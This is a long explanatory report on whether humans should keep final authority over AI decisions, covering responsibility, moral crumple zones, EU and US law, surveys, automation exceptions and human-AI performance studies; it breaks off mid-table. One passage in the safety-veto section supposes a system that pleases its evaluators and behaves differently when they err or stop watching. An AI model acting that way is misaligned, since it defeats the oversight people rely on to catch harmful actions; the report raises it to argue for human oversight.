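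An obvious way to close the gap is to have a human check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this "the trivial solution" in discussing a system that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. The system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, and nobody would need it if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. He also thinks humans cannot supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or works too fast for anyone to follow.

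The responsibility gap therefore supports a human final say less than people might expect. Matthias thinks society will keep using these machines and must change its moral practices and laws to deal with the gap. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost, for instance through insurance and taxes. Victims then get compensation but still have no one to blame.

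### The moral crumple zone

Giving a human the final say can make responsibility less fair if she has little control over the outcome. Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots control and removed some of the usual protections. One of the pilots then raised the nose, and the wings lost lift. To recover from such a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose.

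The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it brought the readings back into range and set off the warning again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

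French investigators listed problems with the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the pilots' actions, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish objects that automation has spread control among pilots, engineers and software while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they suddenly had to fly one by hand in an emergency. Decades of research suggest that people who mostly monitor automation are bad at taking over from it suddenly.

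It is harder to say how much blame was misplaced when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a video. She may well have been careless, but she had not chosen to disable the automatic braking. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

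Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine display that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones when an accident attracts immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

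A human with final authority always appears to have had a chance to prevent a bad decision, whether or not that chance was real. This weakens the argument from responsibility but does not defeat it. Bonderud quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who warns that shared accountability often leads to no accountability. Someone harmed by a decision also benefits from having a named person to approach. That person could be the manager who chose the system, set its limits and can withdraw it. That manager often has more control over the outcome than an employee who must approve hundreds of the system's recommendations a day.

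### A person deserves to have another person consider her case

Suppose an employment office suspends benefits after three missed appointments, unless the person was ill. A man misses his third appointment because his father is dying. A rule-based system finds no exception for this and suspends his benefits. A statistical model might do the same because people with similar records have usually stopped looking for work. A caseworker can see that his reason is as good as illness, even though the rules don't mention it.

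*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls what the caseworker offers "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes a related argument about courts, that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas the law's traditional authority rests on carefully evaluating the individual.

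Individual justice requires someone who can recognise a good reason that nobody has listed. A programmer could add an exception for people with a dying parent, but the next case might involve a flooded house or a kidnapped child.

This conflicts with another part of justice, treating similar cases alike, because another caseworker might suspend the man's benefits. Binns accepts that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and warns that some people may receive more human judgement than others. For example, if an office reviews only the cases of people who complain, those who write confidently in the official language will get individual attention, while the office will simply apply the rule to everyone else.

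Huq also questions whether people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves even when it makes no difference to the result. If they do, one would expect American criminal law to reflect it, since it lets defendants represent themselves. But most defendants have lawyers, so he concludes that the law mainly protects their freedom to choose a representative. He is also suspicious of appeals to "dignity", a word the US Supreme Court has used in five senses, according to one survey.

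The lawyer in this example, however, presents the defendant's reasons to a judge or jury who can understand them and change their minds. So even if the defendant does not have to speak, someone may still have to listen. Huq himself admits that it is hard to make sense of a hearing without a person who listens to the arguments or reads them.

He also points out that humans shape every algorithm, so a right to a human decision has to specify when the human acts. He thinks it can only mean that a human judges the case after the machine has classified the person. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. That right might have helped Catherine Taylor more than a general right to human review, because a better background check would not have flagged her. It would do less for the man whose father is dying,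 since his record is accurate and the rule works as intended.

### Some choices weigh one aim against another

For the patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure, the choice between protecting his kidneys and avoiding falls required a value judgement. A programmer who gives contraindications priority makes that judgement for every patient.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early case for leaving some judgements to people. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement, and argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. The philosopher John Danaher has since developed the political side of the argument. He uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure public decisions, and worries that such decisions lose legitimacy when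 citizens can't understand or take part in them.

The argument for leaving the final decision to a human has a moral premise, that some choices depend on values that no data can settle, and a political one, that whoever makes such a choice for other people should answer to them. Even Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgements. Pearce also says that AI can't handle ethical dilemmas, and Bonderud explains that such tools seek the most efficient path. That is a weak reason, since designers can give a program goals other than efficiency, but deciding who should choose those goals is harder.

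A human who makes the final decision may be involved too late to make the value judgements behind it. Ji (2026) explains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an organisation makes value judgements when it decides what a system should measure. For example, it may measure a person's need by predicted cost, or merit by a score. An official who then approves the system's ranking makes the final decision, but someone else made the most important choice months earlier. Ji also objects that discussions of oversight usually focus on the professional who uses the system rather than the person it affects.

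The professional may not be the right person to make the choice either. A physician who weighs the risk of falls against kidney function by her own preferences does not obviously have a better claim to decide than a committee that wrote a guideline. The patient has the best claim, because he will live with the result. In public services, a legislature usually has a better claim than an individual caseworker, who could substitute her private opinion of who deserves help for a rule that voters can change.

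A defender of human authority can answer that people need a way to challenge how officials apply rules, not just a vote on the rules in advance. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* argues that the rule of law requires visible, reasoned processes that people can contest, as well as good outcomes. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, calls Robodebt a straightforward failure to pay attention to the norms of administrative justice. Humans working for an elected government chose Robodebt's averaging rule, so human rule-making alone did not make the scheme legitimate.

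A hybrid system that keeps its value judgements in explicit rules makes them easier for patients and physicians to contest.

### A veto keeps errors correctable

One reason to leave the final decision to a human is that people don't understand the machine well enough to be sure it is safe. A system can pass every test and still contain a dangerous error, like the car that reported pedestrians as red lights. Matthias stresses that people can't directly see what a neural network has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of some networks, but not well enough to certify a whole system.

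Testing can't rule out rare errors. A system that makes a serious error in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If hospitals then used it for a million decisions a year, it would make about 3,000 serious errors annually. Even this calculation assumes that real cases resemble the tests.

Doubts about a system's aims are harder to resolve by testing. Suppose one system has learned to help patients and another has learned to produce whatever its evaluators approve of. As long as the evaluators approve only of what helps patients, both systems will get the same scores, but they will behave differently when the evaluators make a mistake or stop watching. Until people can tell such systems apart, a human veto gives them a chance to stop a harmful action that testing did not reveal.

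A veto works only if the human recognises the danger in time and stopping is safer than continuing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators' intervention made things worse. The reactor shut down automatically after a fault, and backup pumps started cooling it, but a relief valve had stuck open and the cooling water was draining away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and a misleading gauge led them to believe there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. A journalist who covered the accident later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps running.

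Elish adds that the operators had been given a bad control room, and that managers had ignored problems with the filter where the trouble started. These facts make the operators less blameworthy, but they don't restore the case for the veto. People need accurate information to use a veto well, and they are least likely to have it in an unexpected emergency.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column republished in *The Straits Times*, notes that military AI can shorten the time between finding and attacking a target from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person who has to approve strikes at that pace may have little real control, and the column warns that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it.

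The best reply to the objection that people can't assess each decision in time is to choose carefully what they can veto. They may still be able to suspend the whole system, restrict it to reversible actions, or prevent it from acting faster than they can follow. Requiring human approval for individual decisions makes most sense when the action is irreversible and waiting is safe. A surgeon can delay a routine operation while a colleague checks the plan, but a pilot can't pause a plane in mid-air, and a patient with meningitis can't wait long for antibiotics.

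### What each argument requires

More accurate machines would weaken some of these arguments much more than others. The table assumes that machines come to make fewer errors than people on these tasks.

| Argument | Effect of greater accuracy | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Weakens, and lapses when humans have nothing useful to add | Human input, with a human decision where the system can't represent what the person knows |
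| Responsibility | Remains | A named person or organisation with real control over the system |
| Respect | Remains | Human judgement in each case or, on a weaker version, a right of appeal |
| Values and legitimacy | Remains | Priorities set by the patient, or by people who answer to the public |
| Safety | Remains until people can verify the system | The power to stop it, with individual approval for irreversible actions |

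The argument from responsibility applies even to an excellent system, because such a system will sometimes harm someone, and that person will still want an explanation. The argument from values also applies, because accuracy has no clear meaning when people disagree about the aim. Greater accuracy reduces the ordinary risks that a safety veto guards against, but a high average score is weak evidence about very rare errors or about how the system behaves outside its tests.

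Only the argument from respect, in Binns's demanding version, requires a human to judge every case. Many people would accept a weaker version that guarantees a human hearing to anyone who asks for one. Under the weaker version, much depends on when the appeal is heard. If the employment office suspends the man's benefits immediately and hears his appeal six weeks later, no human has had final authority, and he may already have missed a rent payment. If an appeal delays the suspension, a human can change the decision before it takes effect.

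The responsibility and values arguments depend more on who controls the system as a whole. A health service could let software approve routine prescriptions if the people who set its priorities published them and agreed to answer for the results. A patient who disagreed with those priorities could still refuse the drug. His right to decide about his own body does not depend on his being more accurate than the software, and it differs from a physician's power to decide for him.

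### The moral case against a human final say

Overriding a system harms people when it makes decisions worse. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool that predicted which homes had defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city returned to human decisions under community pressure and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Each excavation that uncovered a sound pipe used time and money that could have gone to a family with a defective one.

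A 2016 study by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, cited by Huq, estimated that using a model's forecasts to decide which domestic violence defendants to release could cut the share of repeat offenders from 20% to 10%. Other researchers doubt that anyone can reliably predict an individual's violence. But if the estimate is roughly right, insisting on the judge's decision exposes some people to attacks that the model would have helped prevent. Because nobody can identify these people in advance, their interests are easy to overlook when compared with the defendant's.

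Requiring human review can also deny people a service. The cancer system that Matthias discusses was for places without an experienced pathologist, so requiring a pathologist to approve every diagnosis would leave patients there undiagnosed. Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer overall, despite accidents such as Flight 447.

Critics can object that a system that makes fewer mistakes overall could still concentrate them on one racial group. Huq agrees that this would be a serious concern, but he argues that returning to human decisions doesn't solve it, because people can distribute their errors just as unfairly while making more of them.

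The moral case against giving humans the final say is strongest when nearly everyone agrees on the aim and can measure the result, as in the search for lead pipes. A city that gives up a better way of finding them also risks the health of residents who may never have had a say. The case is weaker when people dispute the measurement, as when a bail system counts arrests because nobody can count crimes directly. It is also weak when a patient who understands the risks prefers a doctor's judgement to a more accurate machine, because he is mainly risking his own health.

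## Is there a consensus, and what do laws and professional bodies require?

Governments and professional bodies widely agree that people should be able to intervene in what an AI system does, and that someone should be accountable for the result. They agree much less that a human must make every decision. Laws require this for only a few kinds of decision, and regulators have allowed some machines to act without waiting for human approval.

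Reports of a consensus often run together four different claims. The table applies each of them to hospital software that sets doses of gentamicin.

| Claim | What the hospital has to do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| A human must decide each case | Have a physician approve every order before the pump starts | Let the software draft every order |
| A human must be able to intervene | Give a physician the means to override or stop the software | Let an order go through if nobody objects |
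| A human must be answerable | Make a person or organisation answer for any harm | Let the software issue orders that nobody watches |
| An affected person must be able to obtain human review | Have a clinician reconsider the dose if the patient asks | Let every unchallenged order stand |

Of the four requirements, only the one that a human decide each case ensures that a human exercises final authority every time. A hospital could meet the other three even if no physician looked at most of its orders. Support for "human oversight" is therefore weak evidence that someone wants a human to decide each case.

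### Decisions reserved for humans

European law is clearest about human final authority in the courts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, opens with numbered recitals that explain its purpose. Recital 61, in the text published by the Council of the EU, allows AI tools to support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It also covers tools for mediation and arbitration if the outcome has legal effects, but not purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Recital 61.

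A recital guides how courts read a law but does not create a duty by itself. The binding part of the Act classifies AI that helps judges research or apply the law as "high-risk", and high-risk systems must allow human oversight. This requires only that human intervention be possible, which is weaker than the recital's wording.

The high-risk category includes software that only advises. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches earlier decisions for patterns of legal reasoning and then suggests text for a judge's ruling. Although the judge signs the ruling, the system counts as high-risk because its combined outputs may materially influence the result. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* describes an intensifying debate over whether AI should replace judges, as people consider whether it could match or surpass them in efficiency and consistency.

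The Act's one binding rule that humans must confirm each case covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to recital 73.

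However, the rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these uses, a false match can lead to someone being wrongly detained. Under the exception, police may not need two people to check a match before arresting someone, even though a stadium may need two to check one before turning away a banned supporter.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The law does not require this for approvals, so insurers can automate them.

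The best-known international statement concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is short and not legally binding, and it has no way to verify compliance. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not mention warning systems, although a president who has minutes to respond to a warning depends heavily on the system that produced it.

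UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, applies a similar principle more widely. Under it, humans should make the final decision when that decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. But the *Recommendation* is not legally binding, and its wording is weaker elsewhere, where it states that life-and-death decisions should not pass to AI systems "as a rule".

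Employers have adopted such rules too. According to the *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*, Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The rule depends on the engineer's rank as well as the use of AI, so it resembles the ordinary practice of checking less experienced engineers' work.

### The power to intervene

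Most official texts on human oversight make the weaker claim that a human must be able to intervene. Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of them. It requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

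- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

In decision support, a person who can disregard or override an output has final authority. But Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which can happen after the output has taken effect. If an employment office let software suspend benefits and let a caseworker restore them the next day, it could argue that it meets this part of Article 14, even though no human had final authority over the suspension. Article 14 also doesn't require the caseworker to review every case.

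Article 14 applies only to programs that meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition would probably exclude a calculation like Robodebt's, but it would cover a hybrid system that uses a language model to extract the facts. MYCIN is harder to classify because people wrote its rules, but its inference engine drew conclusions from them, and the Act counts some systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI.

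The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but the July 2026 amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

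The amendment also relaxed a related duty on companies that build or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding. Recital 91 still sets a stricter expectation for high-risk systems, that the people assigned to oversee them have the competence, training and authority to do so.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar but looser approach in its AI Principles. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces official recognition of human oversight to the first version of these principles, from 2019. Under the principles, oversight is a safeguard against misuse and unintended uses, and should be provided in a manner "appropriate to the context".

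"Appropriate" is also the key word in American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the military may develop and use these weapons. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often describe it that way.

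In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. A commander who decides where and when to activate a weapon, and against what kind of target, may have exercised enough judgement even if nobody approves the individual strike. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, when an operator might lack time to approve each shot.

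Many governments want stricter limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The vote shows concern but not agreement on a rule. According to the *Financial Times* column, the choice between fully autonomous weapons and human control was also one source of a 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

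The American Medical Association's 2023 principles allow AI to influence a clinical decision only if a human intervenes at specified points. A physician's judgement should come earlier in the process when the possible harm is greater. For example, software that suggests a skin cream could do more before a physician reviews its output than software that suggests chemotherapy. The principles rule out fully automated clinical decisions, but they leave developers and hospitals to decide where the human intervenes.

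### Someone must be answerable

UNESCO's *Recommendation* is firmest on responsibility. It says member states should ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a human being or an existing legal entity, such as a company. It also accepts that people may sometimes hand over control because a system works better than they do, but it says that humans must make that decision and remain responsible afterwards. The passage that people cite in support of human oversight therefore also endorses automation in limited contexts.

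Under recital 79 of the AI Act, a specific person or company, called the provider, likewise takes responsibility for putting a high-risk system on the market, whether or not it designed the system. This partly answers Matthias's worry about machines whose behaviour nobody controls, because the provider accepts a legal role before anyone uses the system. Who pays for a particular injury depends on other laws.

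Medical regulators put responsibility on the clinician instead. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This applies whether the physician follows a wrong recommendation or ignores a correct one. The advice assumes that a physician makes the decision, but it regulates who answers for the outcome. If a physician has 30 seconds per case, the advice exposes her to the unfair blame that Elish describes.

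Researchers often combine claims about who should decide with claims about who should be accountable. Scaraggi and colleagues, for example, list both accountability and judging when to accept or override an output among the things that humans do better than AI.

### The right to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Unlike the AI Act, it does not depend on whether the software counts as AI, so a simple program with fixed rules can fall under it.

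The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. In both cases it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The third exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, which must itself contain suitable safeguards.

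The article's general rule therefore comes close to requiring a human to decide each case, but under its exceptions, it often requires only human review on request. A bank that relies on the contract exception can refuse a loan in seconds, and a person has to review the case only if the applicant objects.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every output. European data protection regulators state in guidance that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

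The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Decision support can thus fall under Article 22 even when a human formally decides, if the recommendation largely determines the result.

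The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its plan to simplify EU digital law. The change would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals to Reform Data and AI Laws* explains. Under the present wording, a loan applicant can argue that automation isn't "necessary" because the bank employs people who could assess the loan. The proposal would remove that argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move away from the current prohibition with limited exceptions.

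EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later welcomed a compromise text among member states that appeared to have dropped the change. By October 2026 the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions a change to the rules on automated decisions. Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position, so the current Article 22 still applies.

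Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already chosen the looser approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with human review on request. Organisations can automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

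The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under recital 93, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people should tell them about this right. An explanation can help someone decide whether to appeal, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the case.

### What surveys of opinion find

The public strongly supports a human final decision when asked about it directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 and published the results on employment in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). Of those surveyed, 71% opposed employers using AI to make a final hiring decision and 7% were in favour. Far fewer, 41%, opposed using AI to inform the decision by reviewing job applications, and 28% were in favour.

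The distinction may matter less to an employer than to the respondents. If software rejects 950 of 1,000 applications and a manager chooses from the remaining 50, the manager makes the final hiring decision, but no human has considered most of the applicants.

Pew asked people how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable. The question did not specify how the provider and the AI would divide the work, so some respondents may have pictured a doctor who checks the AI's suggestion and others a doctor who simply passes it on. Pew also ran the survey only weeks after ChatGPT was released, and opinions may have changed since people began to use such systems daily.

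*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which participants were reluctant to use medical AI even when it performed as well as a human provider, partly because they believed a machine would neglect what was unique about them. Their reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human who made the decision. This suggests that patients are more willing to accept AI when a human has the final say, though it does not show that the human improves their treatment.

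In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Overall, 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result, though the wording was reasonably neutral. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that American opposition fell when the question added that such weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. People who oppose autonomous weapons in general may therefore accept some of them in particular circumstances.

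AI researchers held similar views in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine learning researchers by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues. Of those surveyed, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics.

None of these questions covered who should decide when the machine is known to make fewer mistakes than the human. People may oppose AI hiring because they believe a person deserves a human decision, or just because they expect the software to be bad at it. Better software would resolve only the second objection.

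### Where machines are allowed to decide

Aviation has an exception that followed a disaster. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses fixed rules. When two planes get too close, their systems exchange signals so that one instructs its pilot to climb and the other instructs its pilot to descend.

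An air traffic controller, working alone with some of his equipment out of service, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their plane's collision avoidance system (TCAS) gave an instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's gave an instruction to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo pilots followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided less than a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

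The controller's instruction would have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, but he did not know that TCAS had told its crew to descend. Following TCAS is safe only if both crews do it, because each instruction is based on the assumption that the other crew will follow theirs. An override by one crew can therefore be worse than having no system. German investigators found that the rules on what to do in such a conflict had been incomplete and partly contradictory. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must stop giving instructions to a plane once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre.

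The pilot still moves the controls in that case, but in the American F-16 fighter, a system called Auto GCAS takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground. It compares the predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns and could not have approved the maneuver. A conscious pilot can override the system, and its designers made it wait until an alert pilot would normally have acted, so that it would not interfere with deliberate low flying.

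Medicine has exceptions unrelated to speed. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device authorised to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without.

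Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 100 have the disease. The device finds about 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 95 of the 900 who do not have it. An eye specialist examines everyone who is referred and can correct those false alarms, but nobody reviews the images of the 13 missed patients, who may wait a year for another test. Regulators accepted this partly because many people with diabetes never get their eyes examined, so for some patients the realistic alternative is no test, as with Matthias's cancer detector.

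ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. It leaves every other image to a radiologist, which is a form of deferral. Here too, the errors that no human catches are diseases the system misses.

In a newer case, Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew prescriptions without a physician. The software only decides whether to continue a drug that a clinician has already chosen. That still requires judgement, because a drug that suited someone last year can become dangerous if their kidneys have weakened.

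The two aviation systems are exceptions because time is short, and the eye test is one because access to specialists is limited. All these exceptions involve a narrow task with an aim that hardly anyone disputes, such as avoiding a mountain or detecting a treatable eye disease. This lets people measure how well the system works before they rely on it and withdraw it if it works badly. Humans also keep control over the surrounding decisions, with the pilot choosing where to fly and the eye specialist and patient choosing the treatment.

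Even in the exceptions, someone is still expected to take responsibility. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance for them. The maker of IDx-DR has done so. Its customers can use the device without putting a physician's name on a result that no physician has checked.

An autonomous weapon that selects its own human targets may have as little time to act as Auto GCAS has when a fighter plane is heading for the ground, but people dispute whom it may kill, testers can't recreate every battlefield, and nobody can correct a mistaken strike afterwards. A system that intercepts incoming missiles is much more like Auto GCAS, which may be why the Pentagon exempts some defensive systems from the reviews it requires for other autonomous weapons.

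## Are decisions better when a human has the final say?

People advised by an AI system usually make better decisions than people without it, but often worse ones than the system alone. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, trials with doctors and records of judges' bail decisions. Nearly all of these studies used statistical or neural models rather than hybrids.

### The average result of 106 experiments

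The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results bear directly on human final authority.

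Some of the experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If an AI alone scores 80 on average, people using it score 77, and s is 13, then g without J is (77 − 80)/13, or −0.23.

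Vaccaro and colleagues found this same average, −0.23, when they compared human-AI combinations with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, ran from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores alone, a small loss where most people would have expected a gain.

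The combinations did much better than humans alone, with a g of 0.64. This puts the average combination at about the 74th percentile of unaided humans on the same bell curve. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, adds that the combination outperformed humans alone in 85% of the studies. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because Vaccaro and colleagues saw signs that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results for this comparison, though they saw no such signs for the −0.23.

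The right baseline depends on what an organisation could do instead. If the law forbids a hospital to automate a decision, the hospital should compare its physicians with and without the AI, and the AI will probably help. If the hospital could let the software decide, it should also make the stricter comparison, between physicians using the AI and whichever is better alone, the software or the physicians. Even then, the hospital has to know in advance which of the two is better, whereas the experiments could determine this afterwards.

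The overall average also hides large differences. The table compares the combinations with the better of human and AI alone.

| Experiments | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than humans alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Humans better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

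Participants in decision tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then had to choose between the two answers.

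Assigning separate parts of a decision to the human and the AI in advance might also help. In the three experiments that did this, the combinations did better on average than either alone (g = 0.22), but that is too few experiments to rule out chance.

### Choosing between two answers

The strongest pattern in the table is that the combination tended to win when humans were better than the AI and lose when humans were worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same screen layout and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

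| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Humans with AI |
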